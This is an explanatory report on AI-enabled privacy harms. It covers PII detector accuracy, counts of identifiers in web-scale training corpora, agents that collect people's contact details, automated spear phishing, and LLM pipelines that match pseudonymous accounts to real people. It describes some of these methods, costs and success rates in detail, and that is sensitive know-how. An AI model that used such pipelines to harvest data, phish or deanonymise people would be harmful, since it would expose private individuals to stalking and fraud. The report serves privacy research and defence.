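| SPY (medical) | 0.464 | 0.273 | 0.498 | 0.702 |
| SPY (legal) | 0.453 | 0.285 | 0.502 | 0.587 |

The filter scored much higher on PII-Masking-300k, the dataset OpenAI had chosen for its main result, than on any of the others. Uppala's score of 0.855 on that dataset is still below OpenAI's score of 0.926 for spans before the correction. He used a sample of 2,000 texts and did not apply OpenAI's initial clean-up of the labels, which may explain some of the difference.

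The two SPY scores are misleadingly low because a detector loses precision on SPY when it correctly finds details belonging to anyone other than the person asking the question. For this reason, *GLiNER Guard* (2026) reports only recall on SPY. By that measure, the filter did well on the medical questions, finding 82 per cent of the labelled details, while GPT-4o found 95 per cent.

Measured accuracy can depend more on the labels than on the choice of detector. In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, Hsu and Berlin (2026) had GPT-5 Mini relabel two datasets according to detailed written definitions. One of the original labels marked a passport number in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!", where nothing suggests a passport. With the same output, their own detector was credited with finding 92 per cent of Social Security numbers under the new labels and 24 per cent under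 the old ones. The new labels are also open to doubt. Two other language models reviewed a sample of the labels removed from five categories and agreed with only 68 and 72 per cent of the removals.

All four detectors found at least 98 per cent of email addresses under either set of labels. For phone numbers, their ranking depended on the dataset. Under the new labels, Privacy Filter had the highest recall on one dataset (0.948) and the lowest on the other (0.866). Some errors put an identifier in the wrong category. One detector labelled a credit card number in a German sentence as a phone number, so a harvester using it would have stored the card number in the wrong column.

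Hsu and Berlin set each detector to raise a false alarm for any one category in at most 0.1 per cent of 100,000 real chatbot conversations. Even at that rate, many flags can be wrong on ordinary web pages, where identifiers are much rarer than in test datasets. If a harvester searches a billion pages for phone numbers with a recall of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, it raises about a million false alarms. If one page in 100 has a phone number, the detector correctly flags 9.5 million pages, and about 90 per cent of its flags are right. If only one page in 1,000 has a number, it correctly flags 950,000 pages, and more than half of its flags are wrong.

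False alarms are much more common in text full of other numbers. In transcripts of mathematics tutoring, 93 per cent of the strings that a Presidio-based system flagged as phone numbers were not personal information, according to *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026). Presidio also missed 159 names in the same transcripts.

A small bug can also greatly reduce accuracy. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (2026) examined a program that removes identifiers from CVs before scoring them. On 300 test CVs, the program removed every email address and 87.9 per cent of phone numbers. It also removed 96.6 per cent of surnames, but only after the researchers fixed a fault that made it miss any name with a middle initial, such as "Ada K. Lovelace".

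### Languages and names

OpenAI reports F1 scores on PII-Masking-300k ranging from 0.914 for Dutch to 0.934 for English. The company then generated similar texts in 13 languages that the dataset does not cover. The filter scored 0.933 in Portuguese and 0.917 in Mandarin Chinese, but only 0.758 in Hausa, which tens of millions of people in West Africa speak. It missed about a fifth of the identifiers in the Hausa texts.

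The differences were larger in short sentences with a clue before the identifier. Recall was 0.956 in English and between 0.71 and 0.73 in Turkish, Indonesian and Arabic. OpenAI also reports a recall of 0.863 for what seem to be the same 1,181 English sentences. It may have calculated the two figures differently. With the lower figure, the gap between English and the other languages is much smaller.

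Uppala found far lower scores for people's names in encyclopaedic text. F1 was 0.397 in English, 0.268 in Hindi, 0.038 in Farsi and 0.027 in Ukrainian. This may be partly because such text often names public figures, whom OpenAI designed the filter to ignore, but that doesn't explain why the filter did so much better in Hindi than in Ukrainian. Uppala considered whether the filter splits words in some scripts into too many tokens, but the scores did not fit that explanation. He thinks a shortage of training text in some languages is a more likely cause, though he could not test this directly.

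Addresses also vary by country. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) reports an F1 of only 0.587 for the filter on 100 synthetic samples that came with its software. Non-English addresses were the largest source of misses.

Names can be difficult to extract even in English. In the Kiji customer-support messages, Uppala measured an F1 of 0.975 for email addresses and 0.394 for names. In the financial documents, names scored higher than email addresses, at 0.795 and 0.659, so which kind of identifier is hardest depends on the dataset.

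Detectors may also miss some groups' names more often than others. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) cites earlier work that found noticeable demographic bias in many free and commercial name detectors. *Unmasking the Reality of PII Masking Models* (2025) attributes such bias partly to a lack of diversity in training data. OpenAI warns that its filter may miss uncommon names and regional naming conventions, but its tests compare languages, not ethnic groups, so they do not measure the problem among people writing in English.

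A tendency to miss unusual surnames would have opposite effects in redaction and harvesting. If a hospital's software misses a patient's surname, the name stays in a file that the hospital believes is anonymous. If a harvester's software misses a surname, that person may be left off the harvester's list.

### Current numbers and their owners

All these benchmarks compare a program's output with the source text or with a person's labels for it. If a club notice still lists a phone number that a member gave up three years ago, a model that extracts the number is scored as correct. This is a fair test of reading accuracy, but it does not check whether the number is current, so someone who calls it may reach a stranger.

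When pages are old, many correctly extracted phone numbers may no longer work. If one person in ten changed number each year, about 59 per cent (0.9<sup>5</sup>) of the numbers on a set of pages would still work after five years. A model that copied 98 per cent of the numbers correctly would produce a list in which only about 58 per cent of the people were reachable, and perfect copying would raise that to only 59 per cent.

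Shen and colleagues check whether a model assigns a number to the right person within one text, but not which of a country's many people named Daniel Marsh that person is. Identifying that person depends on record linkage, which none of these scores measure. *REDACT* (2026) notes that public benchmarks also had not recorded whether a text really discloses an identifier or only gives a hypothetical example or part of a number.

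Researchers could test whether extracted phone numbers are current by calling them or by comparing them with a phone company's records. Either would mean contacting or looking up thousands of people who never agreed to take part. Using invented profiles would avoid that problem, but researchers couldn't test whether the numbers are current because the people in the profiles have no real phones.

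## Counts of personal identifiers in web-scale text collections

How much a harvester could gain from extraction software depends on how many personal identifiers public text contains. Researchers have tried to count them in web-scale collections, which hold hundreds of millions or billions of pages copied from the web. Different teams' estimates are fairly close for email addresses, but their estimates for phone numbers in one well-known collection differ by a factor of more than 100.

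### Common Crawl and the collections made from it

Many of these collections start from Common Crawl, an archive that a nonprofit of the same name has built since 2008. Its crawler, a program that visits and saves web pages, copied 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts between 7 and 20 August 2026, according to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). About 0.7 billion of the page addresses were new, and the crawler had visited the other two-thirds before. Common Crawl reports that the October crawl contains 2.16 billion pages, about twice the number used in the earlier cost estimate.

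*Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) describes the three kinds of file in each crawl: raw web server responses, extracted metadata and plain text. The compressed plain text from August is 5.84 tebibytes and would fit on one 8-terabyte hard drive. Anyone can download the files from Amazon's cloud storage, and Common Crawl announced in 2026 that web browsers can also fetch them directly.

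Developers of language models usually filter Common Crawl before training on it. C4 contains about 365 million English documents from the April 2019 crawl. It excludes pages that contained obscene words or placeholder text, or that had fewer than five sentences. Other developers have made larger collections from Common Crawl, such as OSCAR and mC4. The Pile combines 22 smaller datasets that include research papers, patents, subtitles and programming forums.

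Stella Biderman, Kieran Bicheno and Leo Gao acknowledged in *Datasheet for the Pile* (2022) that the Pile's creators released it without knowing how much sensitive information it contained, though they expected it to contain some. The creators had not notified the people concerned or analysed how the dataset might affect them. The creators of some later collections mask email addresses and phone numbers.

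### Estimating a total from a checked sample

Nobody can read 365 million documents, so auditors run a detector over the whole collection and check a small sample of its matches by hand. Subramani, Luccioni and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Personal Information in Training Corpora*, ran Presidio on C4 and checked 200 random matches of each type. Multiplying the number of matches by the share that were correct gives an estimate of the number of real identifiers:

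| Detail | Matches in C4 | Correct in sample | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 1.44 billion | 52% | 751 million |
| Phone number | 19.6 million | 95.5% | 18.7 million |
| Email address | 9.1 million | 99% | 9.0 million |
| International bank account number | 4,777 | 98.5% | 4,700 |
| Credit card number | 61,405 | 2.5% | 1,500 |
| US Social Security number | 2.35 million | 0% | 0 |

Raw match counts can be misleading. A set of regular expressions matched 22.3 million phone numbers, more than Presidio did, but only 67.5 per cent of the sampled matches were correct, which gives a lower estimate of 15.1 million.

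The estimates also vary in precision. Allowing for sampling error, Presidio's matches include between about 18.1 and 19.3 million real phone numbers. The estimate for credit cards is based on only five correct matches, so the true figure could be from about 500 to 3,500. The estimate of zero for Social Security numbers is even less certain. Even if 1.5 per cent of the matches, or about 35,000, were real, a sample of 200 would contain none of them about one time in 20. C4 does contain some real Social Security numbers, because the researchers came across a page that listed those of dead people with their full names.

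This method cannot measure how many identifiers the detector missed. To count those, someone would have to read whole documents, most of which contain no identifiers. The researchers also decided against hiring outside workers to label the matches, because that would have exposed the personal details to more people.

About 98 per cent of the documents with a match had six or fewer matches. The researchers also read the 100 documents with the most matches, which had between 999 and 6,888 each. Of these, 31 were lists of mobile numbers with the owners' full names and phone companies, and eight were American voter lists with names and addresses. Five contained family trees, five contained bank transaction records, and eight listed companies' IP addresses. The rest were lists of product codes and similar numbers that the detectors had wrongly flagged as identifiers. Someone harvesting personal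 data would hardly need a language model for the phone and voter lists, since they already match names to numbers or addresses.

### Conflicting counts of phone numbers

Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, searched ten collections with regular expressions and checked 100 matches of each type in each collection. Their estimates for five of the collections were:

| Collection | Documents | Email addresses | Phone numbers | Phone matches correct in sample |
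|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 365 million | 7.6 million | 19.7 million | 92% |
| OSCAR | 432 million | 62.8 million | 107 million | 91% |
| RedPajama | 930 million | 35.2 million | 70.2 million | 94% |
| The Pile | 211 million | 19.8 million | 38 million | 65% |
| mC4-en | 3.9 billion | 201 million | 4 billion | 66% |

The figures for C4 are close to those from Presidio. C4 has far fewer email addresses per document than OSCAR, although both come from Common Crawl. OSCAR's documents are longer on average, which explains only part of the difference. C4 also excludes pages with fewer than five sentences, which may have removed many contact pages.

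In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) recounted the identifiers in the Pile, which had also been counted in 2023. They wrote stricter patterns for American and Canadian phone numbers, which reject a string if more digits follow it or its area code is invalid. Further rules check the surrounding text for signs that a string is a part number or an ISBN. They checked 1,750 matches from their own detectors and the 2023 ones, and estimated that the Pile contains 12.6 million email addresses, about two-thirds of the earlier figure. Their estimate for phone numbers was 278,000, plus 29,000 written with the country code, compared with 38 million in 2023.

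Elazar and colleagues judged 65 of 100 phone matches in the Pile to be correct, whereas the 2026 team judged almost none of the matches from the same detectors to be correct. The gap is too large to be due to chance. The 2026 team deliberately sampled each of five kinds of source, and the teams may also have had different standards for what counts as a phone number.

The Pile contains a lot of code, mathematics and scientific writing, where long numbers are common. One false match was 2147483647, the largest value a common type of computer variable can hold. It matched because it has ten digits and begins with 214, a Dallas area code. Even with the stricter rules, only about 22 per cent of the matches were real phone numbers.

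The lower estimate is more credible for the Pile because the 2026 team tested its patterns against this kind of error. But strict rules can reject real phone numbers, and neither team measured how many its detectors missed. The recount does not show that the estimates for C4 are equally inflated, since C4 consists of ordinary web pages and two detectors gave similar results for it.

### Why most matches can be wrong

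As in the earlier example of a billion web pages, a detector can return mostly false matches when the identifiers it looks for are rare. Suppose a collection contains 1,000,000 strings of digits, of which 1,000 are private phone numbers. The others are prices, part numbers, office phone numbers and so on. A detector with 95 per cent recall finds 950 of the private numbers. If it also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 999,000 strings, it returns 9,990 false hits, and its precision is:

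950 / (950 + 9,990) = 8.7 per cent

Better recall would barely raise precision. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, even a detector that found all 1,000 private numbers would have a precision of only 9.1 per cent. Cutting that rate to 0.05 per cent would leave about 500 false hits and raise precision to about 66 per cent.

A detector is unlikely to reach such a low rate using the digits alone. The surrounding words usually show what kind of number it is. For example, "Ring her brother Tom on" suggests a private phone number, and "replacement bearing" suggests a part number.

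*Detecting Sensitive Personal Information in Japanese Pre-Training Corpora for Large Language Models* (Minamoto, Oda and Kawahara, 2026) reports a similar fall in precision on Japanese text from Common Crawl. The researchers trained classifiers to find texts that disclose an identifiable person's illness, disability or involvement in a crime, as victim or suspect. Their best small classifier had a precision above 95 per cent on test data in which one text in ten was a real example. When they ran it on about a million web texts that mentioned people's names, about 46 per cent of the hits they checked were correct. Most of the others discussed illness, disability or crime without disclosing such a fact about an identifiable person.

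Rarity was probably not the only cause. The researchers had chosen negative test examples that two language models both labelled harmless, which may have made the test too easy. About 70 per cent of the hits from gpt-oss-120b, a much larger language model, were correct on the web texts.

The full Japanese collection has 184 million texts, so speed also matters. The researchers estimated that their best small classifier would need more than a month on eight graphics processors. A simpler word-frequency classifier could finish within a day on eight ordinary processor cores, but only about 22 per cent of its hits were correct. They suggest using a fast classifier only as a first filter. They also warn that someone could misuse their classifier to collect sensitive facts, and have not yet decided whether to release it.

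### CVs and identity documents in CommonPool

Text can also appear inside images, where a search of web text will not find it. CommonPool is a collection of 12.8 billion captioned images drawn from Common Crawl's archives for 2014 to 2022. Its makers published only a table of captions and image URLs, and a script that downloads the images from the original websites.

In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) examined a random 0.1 per cent of the collection, or 12.8 million images and captions. They used software to read the text in the images, then flagged possible identifiers with Presidio and keyword searches. They also checked flagged images by eye because many of Presidio's matches were wrong.

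The researchers' keyword search for CVs and cover letters produced 3,634 downloadable images. After they removed illegible documents, obvious fakes and images of other things, 805 were left. For 168 of these, they found a public profile or news article that mentioned the same name and shared at least three details with the document, such as a job title, city or graduation year. Since the sample was a thousandth of the collection, this suggests about 168,000 such documents in total, or between 136,000 and 200,000 allowing for sampling error. The real number is probably higher, because the search missed some CVs and many real people have no public profile.

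Most of the 168 documents included a phone number, an email address and a postal address. Some also included information about other people, such as referees' contact details or children's dates of birth. Elsewhere in the sample, the researchers found passports, driving licences, Social Security numbers, and credit cards with their security codes. They also found a child's passport, and a picture of an unconscious child in hospital, captioned with the child's full name and condition.

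### Shared chatbot conversations

ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot let users create a public link to a conversation. Some users did not realise that search engines and web archives could copy the linked page. For *Chatbot Confessions* (2026), Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues collected 102,627 of these conversations in August 2025 and analysed 100,342, including 87,035 from ChatGPT.

Regular expressions first replaced details such as email addresses with coded placeholders. A locally run language model then checked the users' messages, but not the chatbots' replies, for private information. It flagged 8,131 conversations, or 8.1 per cent. Among very long conversations, it flagged 407 of 2,036, or 20 per cent.

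Three privacy experts checked a sample of 200 conversations, in which the model had a precision of 83 per cent and a recall of 69 per cent. These results cannot apply to the whole collection. In the sample, the model wrongly flagged 14 of the 100 conversations that contained nothing private. At that rate, it would have flagged at least 14 per cent of the collection. The sample was therefore probably harder than the collection, and the true share of conversations with private details could be well above or below 8.1 per cent.

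Locations were the most common type of detail, at 39 per cent of the issues that fell into a single category, but their count is also one of the least reliable. In the sample, the model flagged locations about twice as often as the experts did, partly because it included general mentions of cities. Contact details such as email addresses and phone numbers were much less common, at 9 per cent.

Mollaeefar and colleagues argue that private conversations may contain even more personal information than the ones they studied, because users had considered those suitable for sharing. This is plausible, but they cannot test it with their data.

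### What the counts leave open

These audits count how often identifiers appear, which can differ greatly from the number of people exposed. A shop that prints its phone number at the bottom of 5,000 web pages can add 5,000 to the total, while a member's number in a single club newsletter adds one. Duplicate documents also inflate the totals. Elazar and colleagues found that about half of the documents in RedPajama were duplicates. The 4 billion phone numbers in mC4-en, about one per document, must therefore include many repeats.

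The audits of C4 and the Pile did not separate business numbers from private ones. Hong and colleagues tried to do this for the addresses in CVs but often could not. Of the 112 documents with a postal address, 11 identified it as a home address, six identified it as a work address, and the other 95 did neither.

Like the benchmarks, the audits did not test whether details were still current, and CommonPool draws on crawls as old as 2014.

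It is also often unclear who published the information. People usually write their own CVs, but 20 of the 168 documents appeared on more than one image-hosting site, and somebody else may have uploaded the copies. The researchers searched a public web archive to find out when the documents first appeared, but it had records of only 70. In C4, the voter lists and a set of pages from a reverse phone lookup site, each about a single number, were almost certainly published by someone other than the people they describe.

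### Copies that remain after a page is deleted

If Marta Quill's club deletes its newsletter, that removes it only from the club's website. If Common Crawl copied the newsletter in April 2019, the text is still in that month's archive. The text may also be in C4 and on the computer of anyone who has downloaded C4, and a model trained on the text may be able to repeat it. The club has no practical way to find everyone who holds a copy.

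All of CommonPool's image links worked when its makers built it in March 2023, but 21.4 per cent failed when Hong and colleagues tried them in April 2025. The captions of the missing images, including some that mentioned credit cards or Social Security numbers, were still in the table. Anyone who downloaded the images in 2023 could still have them too. The website that distributes CommonPool and its related datasets had recorded 2.2 million downloads.

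Website owners can ask crawlers to stay away in a file called robots.txt. Common Crawl's crawler obeys these requests, but adding them now does not remove pages from collections others have already made. The site's owner controls the file, and may not be the person whose details appear on the page.

Publishers have also sent Common Crawl legal requests to opt out, and it has published a list of them. In 2025, *The Atlantic* accused the organisation of lying to publishers about its activities. Common Crawl's executive director, Rich Skrenta, called such accusations "untrue", according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims*. Even if Common Crawl removed every page that publishers asked it to, copies would remain in C4 and other collections.

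People who complain to the maker of a collection may be referred to the original website. Someone found their medical records through LAION-5B, an earlier collection similar to CommonPool, and asked for the records to be removed. One of LAION-5B's makers replied that the website hosting the images was responsible, because the collection contained only links.

The public links to chatbot conversations no longer work because the companies changed their sharing systems or removed old conversations after public criticism. Mollaeefar and colleagues had already copied the conversations and have promised to delete their copies after publishing the study, but nobody knows how many other people collected the same conversations.

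## Experiments in compiling profiles of named and anonymous people

Several research teams have tested how much software can find out about an individual, which counts of identifiers do not show. Some gave the software a name or an email address and measured what other information it could provide about the person. Others gave it anonymous writing and asked it to identify the author, a task known as deanonymisation.

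### Contact details of computer scientists

Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Go Online*, tested how well agents collect contact details. An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a search engine, and decide its own next step. For each of ten highly ranked universities, the researchers asked models from mid-2024 to list the computer science professors, then to find each professor's email address, phone number, office address and personal web page.

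Each model ran in three versions. One had no web access, one could read search results, and one could also open pages and follow links. These are the results for the version that could follow links:

| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Professors correctly named | 570 | 612 |
| Email address found | 95.9% | 94.6% |
| Office address found | 91.2% | 88.6% |
| Personal web page found | 77.7% | 92.0% |
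| Phone number found | 71.4% | 62.4% |

The version limited to search results found fewer phone numbers and office addresses. Search engines return short excerpts from pages, and an excerpt from a staff list can mix several professors' details.

Without web access, Claude could draw only on what it had memorised. It produced 1,384 names, of which 795 were professors. Its link-following agent named 612 professors, so it missed at least 183. The percentages in the table cover only the professors the agent named and don't account for those it missed.

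The scoring was also generous. Kim and colleagues asked for each person's details five times, partly because phone numbers change, and counted a success if any of the five answers matched information online. If the attempts were independent, a model that gave the right email address 47 per cent of the time would score 95.9 per cent, since 1 − 0.53<sup>5</sup> is about 0.96. Repeated attempts probably tend to succeed or fail together, so the rate for a single attempt is likely higher than 47 per cent. But a harvester who got five different phone numbers would have no list of correct answers to check them against.

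The agents also looked for students in the research groups of 50 of the professors. GPT-4o's link-following agent listed the students' names with a precision and recall of 0.99. Claude's agent scored above 0.9 on both, but it found no student list on a tenth of the professors' sites because it tended to stop searching when no link was clearly labelled. The agents found fewer contact details for students than for professors because students had published fewer.

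Kim and colleagues found that the agents that read only search results took an average of 9 seconds and cost 2.2 cents to collect one person's details, or about $13 for 600 people. An agent that opens whole pages would probably cost more because it has more text to read.

Professors are unusually easy targets because universities publish their contact details for students and colleagues, while a piano tuner like Marta Quill may have no page listing hers. The researchers' local ethics rules exempted the study from review, partly because the information was already public, reasoning that Nissenbaum disputed. The researchers deleted the files of personal details after a conference accepted their paper.

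### Research for phishing messages

Kim and colleagues also tested whether gathering information about a person makes a phishing email more persuasive. They recruited 60 volunteers and had models write emails to them, starting with only their email addresses. The volunteers read the emails in a survey and reported what they would do. With web search, the number who said they would click the link rose from 6 to 12 for GPT-4o's emails and from 13 to 16 for Claude's. The differences are small, and people may behave differently with a real inbox.

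In the survey, the quality of a profile also depended on the person's job. For every kind of email, at most 12.1 per cent of the academic researchers said that none of the information matched them. Among people with other jobs, the figure reached 40.7 per cent, even for emails written with web search.

Fred Heiding and colleagues measured actual clicks in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024). Their software researched each target, compiled a profile and wrote an email based on it. They divided 101 participants into four groups:

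| Email | Recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing email | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by software | 54% |
| Written by software with human help | 56% |

The software clearly did better than ordinary phishing. The evidence that it equalled human experts is weaker, because each group had only about 25 people. The true click rate for the automated emails could be from about 35 to 72 per cent. The study also doesn't separate the effect of the profile from the effect of the writing quality, since the ordinary emails differed in both.

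*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) avoided the ethical difficulty of testing fraud on real targets. Its software wrote phishing emails from public social media data, and volunteers rated how suspicious they seemed compared with real phishing emails. This method protects the targets, but it cannot show whether someone would fall for an email about their own life.

### From a face to a home address

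In 2024, two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, showed that software could compile a profile of a stranger from a face alone. They streamed video from camera glasses to a phone, where their program detected faces and sent them to face search engines (The Harvard Crimson, 2024). The system then identified the person's name, home address, phone number and relatives, according to 404 Media's *Someone Put Facial Recognition Tech onto Meta's Smart Glasses*.

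The students tried it on some people without their knowledge. One was Kashif Hoda. A young man greeted him at a Harvard Square train station and made a remark about his work. WBUR (2025) reported that Hoda learned how the man had recognised him only a month later, from a viral video.

The demonstration shows only that existing services can be combined in this way, because a video of successful identifications does not provide an error rate. Nguyen and Ardayfio did not release their code. The Harvard Library Innovation Lab notes that they published instructions for opting out of the databases they had used.

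### Guessing attributes from posts

To profile an anonymous writer, software has to start from clues in the text, because there is no name or face to search for. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) made the first comprehensive study of how well language models infer personal attributes from text. Using posts from Reddit, a discussion site where most people write under pseudonyms, they found that models could infer personal facts on a scale not previously possible. Removing identifiers from the text did not reliably prevent this.

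Even if a model correctly infers an anonymous writer's attributes, they may not be enough to identify the writer. For example, several women in their forties may tune pianos in the same region. Later researchers therefore combined inference with a search for the person.

### Matching anonymous accounts to people

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, built software that carries out the whole process. Suppose Marta writes on a forum under the name "lowtide", and someone wants to know which of 89,000 named people she is. The software would work in four stages:

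1. It extracts clues from the posts, such as a trade, a region and a hobby, and writes a short summary.
2. It converts every summary into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the software can quickly find the 100 or so people whose summaries are closest to lowtide's.
3. A language model reads the shortlist and picks the best match, and a stronger model may then check it.
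4. The software gives the match a confidence score and names nobody if the score is below a chosen threshold.

Compiling these profiles is record linkage applied to ordinary prose. Raising the confidence threshold makes the software return fewer matches, but a larger share of them are correct. The researchers therefore set the threshold to reach a given precision, such as 90 per cent, and report the recall at that setting.

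In their main test, they took 987 people who had linked to their profiles on LinkedIn, a professional networking site, from their accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. A language model removed names, web addresses and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts. The software then started from each LinkedIn profile and looked for that person's account among about 89,000. It achieved the following recall:

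| Method | 90% precision | 98% precision | 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older matching method | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Embedding search alone | 26.3% | 16.1% | 4.4% |
| Search, then comparison by language models | 54.2% | 50.0% | 45.1% |

Comparison by language models made the most difference when nearly all matches had to be correct. But recall at 99 per cent precision depends on very few mistakes. A recall of 45.1 per cent means 445 correct matches and at most four wrong ones. In a separate test with the same number of candidates, recall was 33.0 per cent at 99 per cent precision, but hardly changed at 90 per cent precision.

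The older method comes from a 2008 study by Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov, who matched anonymous Netflix film ratings to public profiles on a film website. It gives extra weight to rare items that two records share. Lermen and colleagues adapted it to 332 professional attributes, such as programming languages and employers. It scored near zero because it handles prose badly, but it can still work very well on structured data.

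*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with the older method on the Netflix ratings, using a pool of 1,000 users. Given eight slightly altered ratings from one user, GPT-5 picked the right person 99.0 per cent of the time and the older method up to 98.8 per cent. With only two ratings, GPT-5 scored 79.2 per cent and the older method at most 60.2 per cent, but Claude 4.5 scored 53.3 per cent, so language models did not always do better.

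Lermen and colleagues also tried an agent that searched the open web instead of a fixed list. It correctly identified 226 people (67 per cent) from edited summaries of 338 Hacker News accounts and named the wrong person 25 times. It did worse on Reddit, identifying 13 of 25 people who posted about academic life, with five wrong answers, and 9 of 36 who posted about software careers, with one. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, about 50 to 180 times what Kim and colleagues paid to collect a named professor's details, but far less than a human investigator would charge for hours of work.

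### How much a person has written

To test the software on people who had not linked their accounts, Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' histories in two and had it match the halves. In one test, they separated what 9,781 people had posted in a large film forum from what they had posted in five smaller ones. The software could use only the films each person mentioned and what they thought of them.

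Overall recall was just 8.5 per cent at 90 per cent precision, but it rose steeply with the number of films a person had discussed in both places:

| Films in common | Recall at 90% precision |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1% |
| 2–4 | 8.4% |
| 5–9 | 23.2% |
| 10 or more | 48.1% |

In the other test, the researchers split each person's comments into an earlier and a later part, a year apart. Each part contained at least 100 comments. The software searched 10,000 later histories for matches to 5,000 earlier ones, and it correctly matched about a third of the 5,000 at 99 per cent precision. The comments covered whatever people talked about on Reddit, including their jobs, towns and health, which explains much of the improvement over the test that used films alone.

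The software ranked its answers in this test through a tournament in which a language model repeatedly compared two proposed matches and chose the more plausible one. This works only for someone deanonymising many accounts at once, because a stalker interested in one person would have nothing to compare.

### The size of the candidate pool

Deanonymisation gets harder as the number of candidates grows, because more of them resemble the right person. Suppose one forum account in 10,000 fits Marta's LinkedIn profile as well as her own account does. A pool of 1,000 accounts has only about a 10 per cent chance of containing such a lookalike, while a pool of 89,000 would contain about nine on average.

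Lermen and colleagues measured this by repeating the LinkedIn test with smaller pools. The last two rows are projections:

| Candidates | Search and comparison: recall at 90% precision | Search alone: recall at 90% precision |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| 100 | 82.0% | 74.0% |
| 1,000 | 68.3% | 47.6% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 40.3% |
| 89,000 | 55.2% | 26.6% |
| 1 million (projected) | 45.1% | 12.1% |
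| 100 million (projected) | 27.4% | 0.0% |

If everyone were as distinctive as Marta in the example, recall would collapse somewhere between 1,000 and 89,000 candidates. It falls gradually because people differ. Someone whose posts would fit one person in 50 is lost even in a small pool, while a beekeeping patent lawyer who writes about a rare illness may have no lookalike among millions. The researchers summarise the decline with the formula

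recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log<sub>10</sub>(N)

where N is the number of candidates. Each tenfold increase in the pool therefore costs about nine percentage points.

The projection to 100 million is much less certain than the measurements, since it extends the line to a pool more than 1,000 times larger than any the researchers tested. Hacker News users tend to work in technology and resemble one another, so a million people from all walks of life might be easier to tell apart than the formula predicts. But the software would have to summarise all their writing, and many of them would have written very little.

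An attacker can often narrow the list of possible authors. For example, an employer trying to find out who on the staff wrote an anonymous complaint may have only 40 candidates.

### When the right person is not in the pool

In the LinkedIn test, every person had an account in the pool. Outside an experiment, the person may have no account there, and any name or account the software returns will then be wrong. Lermen and colleagues express the effect on precision as:

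precision = πt / (πt + πm + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the share of searches for which a correct match exists, and t is the recall. The error rates are m, how often the software picks the wrong match when a correct one exists, and f, how often it picks someone when no correct match exists.

Precision falls when correct matches are rare, as it does for detectors that look for rare phone numbers. With invented values of t = 0.5, m = 0.02 and f = 0.05, precision is 96 per cent if every search has a correct match and 52 per cent if only one in ten does.

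Lermen and colleagues report that their method still reached a recall of about 9 per cent at 90 per cent precision when only one search in 10,000 had a correct match. The test was too small to be strong evidence for this. To be that precise, the software could make at most about one false match per million searches that had no correct match, and the test included only about 5,000 such searches. A single false match among them would have meant a rate 200 times too high, so the reported figure must come from a threshold at which there happened to be none. Finding none in 5,000 is compatible with a true rate as high as one in 1,700, which would reduce precision to less than 2 per cent.

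### People who try to stay anonymous

People who link a forum account to their LinkedIn profile are not trying to stay anonymous, so they may mention their employer, city and projects freely. The researchers removed only details that pointed directly to the account's owner, and left in universities, local cafés and the names of colleagues. Someone who feared being identified would probably have omitted many of these details from the start.

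A reader made this objection in the comments on *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, the research team's summary of the work. The split Reddit accounts have a similar weakness. Each pair came from a single account, but someone who keeps a second account for secrets may write about quite different things there.

Lermen and colleagues accept that their tests may overstate recall for both reasons. They reply that they could not check a match for someone who has never revealed their identity, and that their methods worked in several settings. They also argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to ordinary accounts, so that a guess is likely to be correct in any setting.

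The last step does not follow, because precision could fall if users were more careful. Suppose the software examines 1,000 accounts, identifies 540 people correctly and names 60 wrongly, giving a precision of 90 per cent. If the users were more careful and the software identified only 54 correctly but still named 60 wrongly, its precision would be 47 per cent. Precision would stay high if the software became less confident when it had fewer clues, and so made fewer wrong guesses as well as fewer correct ones. Researchers could test this with volunteers who had tried to keep an account anonymous and were willing to say afterwards whether the software was right.

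Lermen and colleagues did not run the software on truly pseudonymous Hacker News or Reddit accounts, because exposing their owners would have been unethical. They also withheld their code, data and exact instructions. They published the results because people with moderate resources could already do the same, and users who did not know this could not protect themselves.

### Redacted interviews

The closest thing to a test on people who expected anonymity comes from interviews that Anthropic, the company behind Claude, published in late 2025. The 1,250 interviewees, including 125 scientists, discussed how they used AI at work. Anthropic removed names and other direct identifiers before publishing the interviews.

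Four teams have tried to identify the participants. Tianshi Li examined 24 of the scientists and identified six. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on 33 scientists who had described past research. It named 11, and the researchers judged nine of those names correct. Ko and colleagues also confirmed the identities of six scientists, but cannot tell whether they are the same six as Li's, because neither team disclosed names. *AgentDoxx* (2026) covers all 1,250 interviews and reports 43 verified matches.

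The success rate depends heavily on who is counted. The nine scientists identified were 27 per cent of those Lermen and colleagues tried to identify and 7 per cent of all the scientists, while the 43 people identified were 3.4 per cent of all participants. Scientists are easier to find than most people because their papers describe their work in detail. In one of Ko and colleagues' cases, an interviewee described a research philosophy in words that closely matched a public profile.

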